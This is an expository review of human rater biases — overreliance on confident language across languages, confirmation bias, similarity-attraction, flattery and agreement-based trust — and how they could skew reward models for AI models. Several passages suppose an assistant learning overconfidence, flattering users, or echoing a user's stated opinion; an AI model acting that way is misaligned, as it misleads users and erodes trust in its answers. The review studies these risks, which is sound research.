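Most of these studies used only English. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied how models express certainty in other languages and how people respond. They had GPT-4o and two Llama models answer exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, with examples that prompted the models to include epistemic markers. They collected GPT-4o's Mandarin answers in February 2025 and its other answers in September 2024.

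GPT-4o's choice of markers broadly followed the habits that linguists have documented. Among its answers that included a marker, 42% in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin had strengtheners. In Japanese, 59% had weakeners.

The phrases also differed in strength. The researchers asked three speakers of each language to judge how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded. The English speakers classed "It is likely" as moderately certain, but the German speakers classed "Es ist wahrscheinlich," its usual translation, as weak. The French speakers classed "Je pense que c'est," or "I think it's," as moderate, while the Japanese speakers classed the closest Japanese phrase, which ends in "to omou," as weak. The judges agreed only fairly well, so any single classification could be due to chance.

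To measure reliance, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese, all with self-reported advanced proficiency. They left out Mandarin because the models produced too few weakeners in it. Each participant saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, each with the beginning of an AI answer, and chose whether to use that answer or look it up. In all four languages, people relied more on answers with strengtheners than on those with weaker phrases.

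To estimate the risk from confident errors, Rathi and colleagues multiplied how often people relied on strengtheners by how often a model's answers containing them were wrong.

| Language | Reliance on strengtheners | GPT-4o answers with strengtheners that were wrong | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
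| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

If GPT-4o gives 100 Japanese answers with strengtheners, about 15 will be wrong, and a person will rely on about 12 of those (0.149 × 0.789, or about 12%). The estimate assumes that people rely on wrong answers as readily as on correct ones, which is reasonable here because participants never saw the answers themselves. But the error rates came from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia, so the estimate might not hold for either set of questions.

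The product also covers only answers with strengtheners, which are more common in some languages than in others. In English, 42% of GPT-4o's marked answers had strengtheners, so people would rely on confident errors in about 3.1% of all marked answers. The Japanese figure would be lower if fewer than about 27% of marked answers in Japanese had strengtheners. A full comparison would also have to include wrong answers with weaker markers, which people relied on more in Japanese than in English.

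The reliance rates in the table also do not isolate the effect of language. The English figure averages all three bilingual groups, so comparing it with the French figure partly compares different people. When the researchers compared each person's choices in two languages, French markers had about the same effect as English ones, even though the French rate in the table is the lowest. German speakers relied less on strengtheners in German than in English, and Japanese speakers relied more on every kind of marker in Japanese.

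Rathi and colleagues suggest that people discount Japanese hedges because hedging is the norm in that language. An invented example shows why this would make sense. Suppose speakers of two languages are each sure of what they say half the time. In the first language, they hedge 90% of the time when unsure and 30% when sure, so 25% of hedged statements come from sure speakers. In the second, they hedge 95% of the time when unsure and 80% when sure, so 46% of hedged statements come from sure speakers. A listener in the second language therefore has good reason to take a hedge less seriously.

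This explanation, which the study did not test directly, accounts well for people's greater reliance on Japanese weakeners but less obviously for their greater reliance on strengtheners. Perhaps a strengthener stands out more where most people hedge. Researchers could test the explanation by measuring how often each participant hears a phrase from speakers who turn out to be right, and whether this predicts how much the participant relies on it.

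### Trust in confidence and the meaning of words

The bilingual study supports the claim that people everywhere trust whatever sounds sure to them, since reliance rose with the strength of the marker in each of four languages. The Japanese results are evidence against the separate claim that the same words sound equally sure everywhere, because the same people responded differently to phrases of similar strength when they changed languages. A preference for confidence could therefore be universal even if a translated hedge lowers trust in an answer more in one language than in another.

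The evidence for the first claim is narrow. Everyone in the bilingual study was fluent in English, used an online research platform and may have learned how English speakers express doubt. Testing the same people in two languages is a good way to isolate the effect of language, but it provides less evidence about culture. Someone who speaks only Japanese might respond differently from a bilingual participant. The study also included no African or South Asian languages.

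Differences between groups of participants may matter as much as differences between languages. Zhou's American participants relied on strengtheners 89% of the time in a similar task, compared with 66% for the bilingual speakers answering in English. That gap is larger than the one between English and Japanese in the table, although the two studies also used different phrases.

Relying on an answer is also different from preferring it in a vote. A participant who decides to check a hedged answer elsewhere might still prefer it to a confident one because the hedge gave her a reason to check. Another might rely on a confident answer to a trivia question but vote for a hedged answer about lead in her water. The bilingual study gave participants one unfinished answer at a time, so it cannot show which of two complete answers they would have chosen. A direct test would give raters in several languages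 pairs of answers that differ only in their markers, and record their votes.

Such a test would matter for training as well as for psychology. If a developer trains a reward model mostly on English votes, it might learn to penalize phrases such as "I think" and apply the same penalty in Japanese, where they are normal. An assistant trained with that reward model could learn to sound unusually sure in Japanese, and the bilingual results suggest that people would be especially likely to rely on it.

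## Judging evidence by its conclusion, from the death-penalty study to peer review

Length and a confident tone can sway a rater who has no opinion about the question. Many raters do have an opinion, and they can tell early on whether an answer agrees with it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, weigh or remember evidence in ways that favor what one already believes. Biased weighing matters most for AI training, because raters judge the quality of answers they didn't choose.

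### The death-penalty study

*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the best-known experiment on biased weighing of evidence. The researchers picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of capital punishment from 151 Stanford undergraduates who had filled in a survey. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighboring states. The researchers varied which method went with which conclusion, so a general preference for one method could not explain the results.

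Students first saw a card with a study's result. They then read about the study's methods and what critics said about it, and rated how well done and how convincing the study was on scales from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure with 118 online participants in 2014. The table shows the average ratings of how well done each study was.

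| Group | Study finding deterrence | Study finding no deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters, 1979 | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| Opponents, 1979 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Supporters, 2014 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Opponents, 2014 | −0.6 | 2.3 |

In both years, each group rated the study that agreed with it about 2 to 3 points better than the other study, and also found it more convincing. The 2014 participants gave higher ratings overall, but the gaps were similar, even though they were tested 35 years later and were not all students at one elite university.

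### Biased ratings and changed minds

Lord and colleagues also concluded that reading mixed evidence makes people's attitudes more extreme. After reading both studies, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further toward capital punishment, and opponents 1.7 points further against it.

In the 1979 study, though, both groups reported moving in the direction of the evidence when they had seen only the card with a study's result. Opponents who saw the deterrence result said they had moved 0.4 points toward capital punishment. After reading the methods and criticisms, they said the same study had moved them 0.9 points the other way. The criticisms may have given them reasons to reject a result they had at first taken into account.

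These figures are also the students' own estimates of how much their opinions had changed. A person asked how her opinion has changed may partly report what her opinion is now. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial bias in ratings of essays on two controversial issues, and polarization in self-reported changes. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured attitudes before and after the evidence has found polarization. Kuhn and Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), concluded that some people become more extreme after reading mixed evidence, but not often.

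Guess and Coppock mainly object that the original experiment had no control group, since every student read the same mix of studies. They therefore randomly assigned other participants to read zero, one or two studies on each side. Among people with moderate attitudes, each study that found deterrence raised belief in deterrence by about 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, and each study that found none lowered it by 0.24. Among people with extreme attitudes, the changes were 0.15 and −0.31, although the first was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, videos arguing against a higher minimum wage lowered the minimum wage that people with extreme initial positions wanted by about $1.50. People generally moved toward the evidence, whichever side they had started on.

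So the bias in ratings replicates well, but the hardening of attitudes does not. Both results can be true because a person can call a study poor and still become a little less sure that its conclusion is wrong. The ratings matter more for AI training because a rater's vote records how good she thinks an answer is. She could learn something from a correct answer and still vote against it.

### Where the extra effort goes

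Lord and colleagues suspected that people accept welcome evidence at face value and look for faults in unwelcome evidence. Edwards and Smith (1996) tested this in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* by timing people as they read. They chose seven issues on which students at the University of Michigan disagreed, such as whether it is ever appropriate to hit a child. Four to six weeks after a survey of their opinions, 54 students read one short argument on each side of every issue. The researchers told them to judge only whether the conclusion followed from the reason given, not whether it was true.

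On five of the seven issues, students rated arguments against their own view about half as strong as arguments for it. They also spent longer reading the opposing arguments. When they later had three minutes to write down their thoughts about a conclusion, those who disagreed with it mostly wrote refutations. The other two issues, executing murderers under 16 and random alcohol checks on drivers, were among those the students said they knew least about.

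People may also read opposing arguments more slowly because those arguments are less familiar and so harder to read. Edwards and Smith did not measure familiarity, but they point out that people who read for longer also listed more thoughts, which suggests that these readers were doing more than decoding unfamiliar sentences.

In a second experiment, 85 students at Brown University read one argument against the death penalty. Edwards and Smith chose students with middling scores on a factual test on the subject, so that neither side knew much more than the other. Students who disagreed with the argument listed an average of 5.2 thoughts, compared with 3.5 for those who agreed. Students who disagreed and felt strongly about the issue rated the argument lowest and wrote the most refutations, but they often repeated the same point in different words.

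Giving raters more time may therefore not reduce this bias. A rater who dislikes an answer's conclusion may spend the extra time building a case against it, while checking the other answer only briefly. Paying raters for accuracy may not help either, since it did not reduce the bias in an experiment on morally offensive scientific hypotheses.

### Reviewers and scientists

Journals ask scientists who review a study to judge its methods separately from its results. For *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent an invented manuscript to 75 guest reviewers for the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis* and received 67 reviews. The manuscript described an experiment on whether rewarding children for an activity reduces their interest in it once the rewards stop. Behaviorists dominated the journal, and most of them denied this effect.

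All reviewers read the same introduction and methods. Some saw results that supported the behaviorist view. For others, Mahoney swapped the labels on two curves in the graph so that the same data contradicted it. A third group saw no results. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 0 to 6.

| Version | Methods | Scientific contribution | Recommendation to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results support behaviorism | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
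| Results contradict behaviorism | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| No results shown | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 |

Reviewers recommended the manuscript without results about as warmly as the one with welcome results. That suggests they marked the unwelcome version down more than they marked the welcome one up. A typing error in the methods section gave Mahoney another measure. The section said that eight children had been split into groups of three, which is impossible. Ten of the 14 reviewers who saw unwelcome results pointed this out, compared with 3 of the 12 who saw welcome results.

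The samples were small, and the difference in methods ratings was barely statistically significant. Mahoney also inferred the reviewers' beliefs from the journal they reviewed for instead of asking them. In two other groups, whose manuscripts had ambiguous data, 7 of 13 reviewers noticed the typing error when the discussion favored behaviorism and 4 of 14 when it did not. This is the opposite of what the bias would produce.

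*The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) found the effect in two larger studies. In the first, 297 advanced graduate students in the sciences rated research reports more highly when the reports agreed with their beliefs. The effect was larger among students with stronger beliefs.

For the second study, Koehler wrote to scientists on both sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blogger's account of the paper, reports that 38% of the 195 parapsychologists and 30% of the 131 skeptics replied. Each received an invented report of a telepathy experiment that was either well or badly designed and either did or did not find an effect. Both sides rated reports higher when they agreed with the results. Skeptics did this somewhat more, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

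*Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion* (Hergovich and colleagues, 2010) reports an online experiment with 711 psychologists. They answered questions about their beliefs, including belief in astrology, and then rated a short summary of research that had tried to predict 40 kinds of behavior, such as drinking alcohol or sharing money. Hergovich and colleagues concluded that psychologists, too, show confirmation bias when they judge research.

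Some of the bias in peer review may be a general preference for positive findings. Emerson and colleagues gave 210 reviewers for two medical journals one of two versions of a trial, which either found a difference between treatments or found none. According to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (European Association of Science Editors, 2010), the reviewers found more errors in the version with no difference and gave its methods lower scores. A later field experiment, described in Discover's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results*, found a weaker preference of this kind. Such a preference cannot explain Mahoney's result, because both of his versions contained an equally clear difference.

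None of these studies shows that expertise removes the bias, and expertise might even strengthen it. *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, a conference poster by Doebel and Hassani (2023), reported that beliefs about a hypothesis influenced psychological scientists more than undergraduates. But only graduate students and faculty recognized weak results from experiments, while everyone recognized weak results from correlational studies. Knowledge therefore seems to help people find real problems without making them look equally hard at both sides.

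### Whether skill with numbers makes it worse

In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Dan Kahan and colleagues argued more strongly that people who are good with numbers use the skill selectively, to defend their side. In their experiment, 1,111 American adults read a small table of results. For some, the table showed a skin-cream trial in which 223 users improved and 75 got worse, while 107 nonusers improved and 21 got worse. The users did worse overall, since 75% of them improved compared with 84% of nonusers, but the cream looks effective because 223 is the largest number in the table.

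More numerate people were better at reading the skin cream table. Other participants saw the same kind of numbers presented as crime rates in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. For these participants, numeracy helped mainly when the correct reading suited their politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed more than the least numerate did.

Some later tests reproduced this pattern, and others found that numerate people were no more biased than anyone else. It is safer to conclude that numeracy does not reliably protect people from bias than that it makes them more biased. A company that selected raters by a mathematics test would probably get fewer arithmetic mistakes, but could not count on less partisan votes.

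### Political news and evidence from other countries

In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (2019), Ditto and colleagues pooled 51 experiments on political bias with more than 18,000 participants. In each experiment, people evaluated information that was the same except for whether it favored their political side. The average correlation between favorable information and higher ratings was 0.245, equivalent to a d of about 0.5. Liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255) were about equally biased.

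*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) contains the largest collection of data on how people judge news. It combines 67 research articles in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true news and of false news that fact-checkers had debunked. People rated true news as much more accurate than false news (d = 1.12). In 31 samples, the researchers could also compare news that fit a participant's politics with news that did not.

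Politics had no reliable effect on how well people told true from false, but people were 0.78 standard deviations more skeptical of news that opposed their politics. This score combines the ratings of true and false headlines, so the rating of an opposing headline was about 0.39 lower on average. If that difference can be subtracted from the gap between ratings of true and false headlines, people would still rate a true headline from the other side roughly 0.7 higher than a false one from their own.

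That is reassuring, but political fit would shrink the truth's advantage by about a third, and AI mistakes are often subtler than debunked headlines. When an error is hard to see, the true answer starts with a smaller advantage, and a shift of the same size could put the false answer ahead.

The data from 40 countries do not establish that political bias is the same worldwide, because only 6% of participants came from Asia and 2% from Africa, and the political comparison used 14 of the 67 articles. Americans were somewhat better than participants from other countries at telling true news from false (by 0.23), but about equally skeptical.

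Kaiping Peng and Richard Nisbett argued in 1999 that Chinese people are more willing than Americans to see some truth in both sides of a contradiction. They asked Chinese and American students to rate the plausibility of research findings that seemed to conflict. Americans who saw both findings rated the more plausible one even higher than Americans who saw it alone, while Chinese students who saw both gave more credit to the less plausible one. If this were a general habit, a Chinese rater might be less ready to dismiss an answer that contradicts her own view.

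The result has not replicated well. In *Do Easterners and Westerners Treat Contradiction Differently?* (2015), Mercier and colleagues tested Chinese and French participants using two of Peng and Nisbett's experiments and a new one, and found that the two groups behaved similarly. Neither study tested whether people rate evidence by its fit with their own beliefs, so neither shows how far the death-penalty result extends. The bias is well established in the United States and probably common in Europe, but researchers have barely tested its size elsewhere.

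### When doubt is reasonable

A physicist who reads that someone has built a perpetual motion machine should suspect a mistake, and nobody would call her biased. *Acceptance of anomalous research findings* defends the principle that implausible claims need more evidence. Probability theory supports this principle and implies that a reasonable person will rate studies with the same methods differently when their conclusions are not equally plausible.

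Suppose half of all studies are sound and reach the right conclusion 90% of the time. The other half have hidden flaws and are right only 50% of the time. A reader is 95% sure of some claim. She expects a sound study to agree with her 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1) and a flawed one 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after its effect has appeared, her estimates should be

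$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{agrees}) = \frac{0.86}{0.86 + 0.50} \approx 0.63$$

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{disagrees}) = \frac{0.14}{0.14 + 0.50} \approx 0.22$$

She should think the study that agrees with her is almost three times as likely to be sound as the one that doesn't, even if she sees no difference in their methods. Supporters and opponents of capital punishment might judge the studies differently for this reason alone.

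Edwards and Smith make a similar argument about effort. If a reader loses 1 point for checking an argument and gains 10 for catching an error, she should check whenever the chance of an error is above 10%. That chance is more likely to be above 10% when the argument supports something she thinks is false, so it makes sense to focus her effort on those arguments.

The same example shows that this defense does not justify becoming more extreme after reading mixed evidence. The disagreeing study alone should lower the reader's belief from 95% to 89%, the agreeing one alone should raise it to 98%, and the two together should leave it at 95%. If she threw out the disagreeing study and treated the other as certainly sound, she would reach 99.4%, but she would have used her belief twice, once to choose the evidence and again to weigh it. Most people in the later experiments seem to have avoided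 this error, since they moved toward the evidence they read.

A more serious problem is where the 95% came from. Distrusting the odd contrary study is sensible if that confidence rests on a large body of sound research, but Edwards and Smith doubt that people usually form their views on subjects such as abortion that way. Suppose the reader is 95% sure of many claims but right about only half of them. Even if she calculates correctly, her excessive starting confidence will lead her to give each disagreeing study a 22% chance of being sound, when 50% of them are.

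The defense also depends on what people are asked to judge. Edwards and Smith asked students whether a conclusion followed from a reason, and a false conclusion can still follow. So students who marked down unwelcome arguments were not answering the question they were asked. The most emotional students also repeated one counterargument in several forms, which does not make it stronger.

### A rater who believes that boiling removes lead

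Suppose a rater is 90% sure that boiling removes lead from water. She compares an answer that recommends boiling with one that correctly says boiling doesn't work. If she has no reason to trust one anonymous answer more than the other, their disagreement gives her no reason to change her mind, and she is still 90% sure. Given what she believes, it is reasonable for her to vote for the wrong answer.

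The result is still bad for training, because her vote reflects what she thought before she read anything. If 70% of raters share the misconception and vote by it, a reward model fitted to their votes will score the wrong answer about 0.85 points higher than the right one. On political questions, votes from opposite sides may partly offset each other, but a popular misconception has no opposing camp to offset it.

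A chemist may be just as inclined to judge an answer by its conclusion. She will get this pair right because her belief is correct, and when she searches the answer she disagrees with for faults, she will find real ones. Expertise can thus make the bias harmless on settled questions without removing it. It no longer gives this protection when experts disagree, as the parapsychologists and skeptics did.

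Showing a rater the correct answer before she votes should help more than asking her to be fair, since Edwards and Smith's students ignored an instruction to set their opinions aside. Mahoney's reviewers also judged the methods more evenly when they saw no results, but raters can seldom judge an AI answer without seeing its conclusion.

The way a correct answer is written may help it win votes from raters who disagree with it. The students in the 1979 study briefly accepted an unwelcome result and turned against it after reading its critics, so an answer that lists its own weak points may lose votes among people who already disagree. Explaining why boiling doesn't remove lead (the water evaporates and the lead stays behind) gives the rater something she can check against what she knows about kettles. She may still dislike being told she is wrong, which is a separate reason to vote for the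 answer that agrees with her.

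## Flatterers, similar strangers and advisers who agree

People may prefer sources that agree with them for two reasons. Agreement feels good, and that feeling may carry over to the source. Agreement can also look like evidence of competence, because people who think they are right will assume that someone with the same answer is right too. Learning the right answers might lead a rater to correct a mistaken inference about competence, but it might not change the preference of a rater who simply enjoys agreement.

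### Strangers with matching opinions

In the early 1960s, Donn Byrne found a way to vary agreement while keeping everything else about a person constant. He had students fill in a questionnaire about their attitudes, and later showed each of them the same questionnaire, supposedly completed by another student. Byrne had invented the other student and written the answers so that a set share of them matched the participant's own. Each participant then rated how much they would like the other student and enjoy working with them. The two ratings added up to an attraction score from 2 to 14.

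By 1965 Byrne and Don Nelson could summarize such results with a straight line, where p is the share of items on which the stranger agreed:

$$\text{attraction} = 6.62 + 5.44\,p$$

The line predicts a score of 6.6 for a stranger who agrees with the reader on none of the items, 9.3 for one who agrees on half and 12.1 for one who agrees on all.

Later studies also examined similarity of personality, and some used people who had met. Montoya, Horton and Kirchner (2008), in *Is actual similarity necessary for attraction?*, combined 460 effect sizes from 313 laboratory and field studies. Attraction correlated at 0.47 with actual similarity and 0.39 with perceived similarity (d of about 1.1 and 0.85). Actual similarity mattered most when people had never met, as in Byrne's experiments, and had no reliable effect in existing relationships. A rater who reads two anonymous answers is closer to Byrne's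 students than to someone judging an old friend. But these studies measured liking for a person, and a rater can like an answer's tone without thinking the answer is good.

Byrne proposed that people find agreement rewarding because it reassures them that they see the world correctly, and so they come to like whoever agrees with them. A competing account holds that people treat a stranger's attitudes as information about her. Most people consider their own opinions sensible, so they infer that a stranger who shares them is probably sensible too. Montoya and Horton (2013) compare these accounts, which they call the reinforcement model and the information processing perspective, in *A meta-analytic investigation of the processes underlying the similarity-attraction effect*.

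Byrne's students also rated strangers who agreed with them as more intelligent and better informed, which fits either account. The students might have inferred intelligence from the strangers' answers and liked them for it, or they might have liked the strangers first and rated their intelligence and knowledge more generously as a result.

### Flattery from people and from a computer

A compliment is weak evidence of how much the speaker knows, so flattery is a better test than agreement of whether people reward pleasant messages. The test is imperfect, because someone who already thinks well of herself may hear a compliment as a correct opinion.

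*Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) pooled research on ingratiation, which includes flattering people, agreeing with their opinions and doing them favors. Ingratiation had a small positive effect on performance evaluations and a significantly larger one on liking. The effects also depended on the tactic and how transparent it was. If the same holds for AI answers, flattery should influence raters more when a company asks which answer they prefer than when it asks which is more accurate.

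A person who receives a compliment usually responds to it more favorably than an observer does. Roos Vonk examined this gap in a 2002 paper on why ingratiation works, and *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) draws on Vonk's work to explain it. People want to believe good things about themselves, and praise fits the favorable view most already have of themselves, so they seldom examine the flatterer's motives. Observers get no such benefit from the praise and are quicker to suspect that the flatterer wants something.

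Observers can also think less of the person who accepts the flattery. In 13 studies with 4,612 participants, Rogers and colleagues found that people often saw leaders who did favors for flatterers as naive, and also thought them less competent. However, the participants were judging the leader rather than the flatterer. The leader had also given something away, while a user who enjoys a chatbot's compliment has not done anyone an unfair favor.

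Observers sometimes approve of praise given to others. Chan and Sengupta, in *Observing flattery*, studied compliments that appear sincere. HKUST (2016) gives the example of a salesperson who tells a customer that she has fantastic fashion sense. If the customer has already paid, another shopper has less reason to suspect a sales tactic and may approve of the compliment after thinking about it. But the shopper also spontaneously compares herself with the customer, so her reaction is mixed.

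People can respond to flattery even when they know it is insincere. Medical Economics describes an experiment in which 55 students read a shop's overly flattering advertisement. They had good reason to discount the praise, since the shop obviously wanted their business, but they still rated the shop higher, both when they had little time to think and when researchers asked again a few days later. The effect was stronger among students who had been criticizing themselves and weaker among those who had been affirming their own worth. According to *Does insincere flattery work?*, which quotes the research abstract, people consciously discount such compliments, but their initial favorable reaction persists. If raters respond in the same way, warning them about flattery might change what they say about an answer more than which answer they choose.

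Flattery can influence people even when it comes from a computer, too. In a 1997 experiment by B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass, 41 people worked on a task with a computer. One group received praise they believed was based on their work, another received the same kind of praise after learning that it had no connection with their work, and a third received neutral feedback. People who knew the praise was meaningless still felt better, thought they had done better and rated the computer more favorably than people who got neutral feedback. They responded similarly to people who believed the praise was sincere.

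The study was small, and praise from a computer was more novel in 1997 than it is now. Still, the result makes it less likely that people reward flatterers only because they think the flatterers like them. It also suggests how praise could make agreement more persuasive. People who think they have done well may become surer of their own answers, and so more impressed by a source that gives the same ones.

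### Whether the rater wrote the prompt

People who vote on answers to their own prompts are in the position of the person being flattered, while a paid worker who reads a stranger's prompt is an observer. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) points out that a chatbot's flattery usually has no audience, so nobody is there to find it ridiculous. Having another rater read the exchange provides that audience.

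One answer about lead begins by calling boiling "a careful habit." The woman who boils her water may enjoy the remark, but a worker paid to compare the two answers has no habit to defend and may find it irrelevant or slightly ingratiating. Users' votes could therefore favor flattery even if paid raters' votes do not.

In an invented example, two answers contain the same facts, but one adds a compliment. The people who wrote the prompts choose the flattering answer 60% of the time, and other raters choose it 45% of the time. A reward model trained only on the prompt writers' votes would learn a bonus of 0.41 for flattery. Trained only on the other raters' votes, it would learn a penalty of 0.20, and trained on equal numbers of votes from both groups, it would learn a bonus of 0.10. The combined figure would make flattery look almost harmless, although it had a considerable effect on the prompt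 writers.

A company could test for this by giving both groups the same pairs of answers. The comparison would be misleading if the answers differed in substance, because the woman who wrote the prompt knows better what she was asking. Preferring a friendlier answer that addresses her actual worry isn't bias. Pairs that differ only in the compliment would avoid most of this problem.

Using outside raters should reduce the appeal of personal praise, because the praise is directed at someone else, but it would not do much about agreement on facts. If a paid rater also believes that boiling removes lead, the wrong answer will still confirm her opinion, whoever wrote the prompt.

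### What agreement reveals about an adviser

When nobody says who is right, it can be sensible to judge an adviser by agreement. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, start from a yes-or-no question that two people answer independently. If a judge is right with probability a and an adviser with probability b, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

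$$P(\text{agree}) = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

As long as the judge is right more than half the time, better advisers agree with her more often. A judge who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 62% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 54%. If she takes the agreement rate as the adviser's accuracy, she will rank the two correctly but underestimate both, and the 20 percentage point difference between them will look like 8.

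Now suppose that a rater meets an adviser who is equally likely to be 80% accurate or merely guessing, and they agree on one question. A guesser agrees with her half the time, however good she is. If she is right 70% of the time, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{good adviser} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{0.62}{0.62 + 0.50} \approx 0.55$$

The table repeats the calculation for other levels of accuracy.

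| Chance that the rater is right | Chance that the adviser is good, after one agreement |
|---|---|
| 95% | 61% |
| 70% | 55% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 43% |

In the last row, agreement should make her trust the adviser less. These questions have a tempting wrong answer, such as whether boiling removes lead. She is right on only 30% of them, so a good adviser will usually contradict her. But she can't tell which questions belong in this row. If she knew that she was usually wrong on them, she would switch to the other answer and be right 70% of the time.

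The rater's error grows as she meets the adviser again. Suppose they agree on eight of ten such questions, with each answer independent of the others. If she thinks she is right 70% of the time, she will become 76% sure that the adviser is good. But if she is actually right 30% of the time, she should be only 15% sure.

The table also shows that agreement is better evidence of an adviser's accuracy when the judge is sure of her answer than when she is nearly guessing. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people use an "agreement-in-confidence heuristic", giving advisers more credit for agreement and more blame for disagreement when they are sure of their own answers. This works well if people are sure mainly when they are right.

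A chemist judging answers about water may belong in the first row of the table, where agreement is a fairly good sign. On a question that has misled most chemists, she would belong in the last row with everyone else, and her confidence would make the mistake worse.

### Advisers who share a person's mistakes

The formula assumes that the judge and the adviser make their errors independently. People who read the same news or reason in the same way often make the same mistakes, so they agree more than their accuracy warrants. Pescetelli and Yeung tested how people judge advisers with and without such overlap.

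Participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and judged which held more. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 70% of the time. Participants gave an answer and said how sure they were. They then received advice from one of several fictitious advisers and could change their answer. Half of them heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half received no feedback on individual answers. Participants rated the advisers at intervals, and the researchers measured how far each adviser changed participants' confidence.

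In the first experiment, with 46 people, the advisers' errors were independent of the participants'. Overall, people rated advisers who were right 80% of the time as more competent than those who were right 60% of the time, and feedback made no reliable difference. Among the 23 people without feedback, the effect on ratings just missed statistical significance, but the more accurate advisers did have more influence. So people can learn something about an adviser's accuracy without ever seeing the right answers, though their ratings are weaker evidence of this than their choices.

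The second experiment, with another 46 people, separated accuracy from agreement. The table shows how often each adviser agreed with the participant over ten typical questions, seven of which the participant would answer correctly.

| Adviser's accuracy | Overall agreement | Agreed with correct answers (of 7) | Agreed with wrong answers (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 60% | 5.5 | 0.5 |
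| 60% | 80% | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 60% | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The adviser in the second row is the most useful to a participant who is wrong, because this adviser nearly always tells her so. The adviser in the third row agrees with most of her mistakes.

Without feedback, participants rated advisers who agreed with them more often as more competent, and accuracy had no reliable effect on their ratings, though it slightly affected how much an adviser influenced them. With feedback, ratings depended mostly on accuracy, but agreement still raised them. On a measure of how much of the variation in ratings each feature explained, accuracy scored 0.20 and agreement 0.06.

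Feedback after every answer greatly reduced people's reliance on agreement but did not eliminate it. Pescetelli and Yeung take the remaining effect as a sign that people value agreement for its own sake, which would fit the research on flattery. Participants may instead have lost track of how often each adviser had been right over hundreds of quick judgments, and relied partly on their impression of who had usually agreed with them.

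Advisers who usually agreed with participants had more influence even when they disagreed, so participants were not just dismissing whatever contradicted them at the time. That could be useful if a trusted assistant sometimes corrected its user. But a source can also earn trust by agreeing with a user on questions where she is right, then lead her into a mistake on another.

The third experiment tested whether participants' confidence matters beyond the amount of agreement. The three advisers were each right 70% of the time and agreed with participants equally often overall. One agreed more when participants were correct and sure, another agreed more when they were correct but unsure, and the third's agreement did not depend on their confidence. Among the 23 participants who got no feedback and were included in the analysis, the adviser who agreed more with confident judgments got the highest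 ratings. These were significantly higher than the ratings for the adviser unaffected by confidence, but not significantly higher than those for the adviser who agreed more with unsure judgments.

When participants received feedback, their ranking of the advisers changed, and they gave the highest ratings to the one who agreed with them when they were correct but unsure. This adviser was the most informative, since confirmation is of little use to someone who is already certain. These participants seemed to value advice for what it added. Raters who learned the right answers might likewise come to prefer assistants that help where the raters are weakest.

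Pescetelli and Yeung then simulated what happens when many people judge one another in this way. They created two groups of artificial agents with opposite biases and equal accuracy. Without feedback, the agents came to trust members of their own group more. If they also chose whom to consult based on trust, their biases persisted or grew. When they consulted others at random or often learned the right answer, the biases faded. These results show what can happen under the simulation's assumptions, one of which is that agents never look anything up.

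People judging dots have no stake in the answer and no reason to suspect their advisers. Suspicion changes how people interpret disagreement. Jaquiery's *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* reports an experiment in which 17 people estimated the dates of events with help from two advisers. The same formula generated both advisers' advice, but the researcher described the first as always giving the best advice possible and the second as sometimes trying to mislead. When advice was far from their own estimate, people tended to blame themselves if it came from the first adviser, but to blame the adviser if it came from the second. Even when they rated the advice as honest, they moved 67% of the way toward the first adviser's estimate and 48% of the way toward the second's.

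The sample is very small, although an earlier study with the same design gave the same results. The result suggests that a rater who thinks an AI model is trying to help might take it as a sign that she is wrong when the model contradicts her, while a rater who distrusts the company behind the model might count the same contradiction against it.

Agreement from a model can also be uninformative. If an assistant repeats whatever opinion the user has stated, it agrees with her whether or not it is otherwise accurate, so her estimate of the chance that it is a good adviser should stay at 50%. If she treats it as an independent source, she will raise that estimate anyway. Its agreement would be more informative if she asked the question without revealing her opinion. Agreement with raters who vote on answers to other people's prompts is also more informative, provided the model has no access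 to their opinions. The model may still share their misconceptions if it learned them from the same kinds of text.

### Self-enhancement in East Asia and the West

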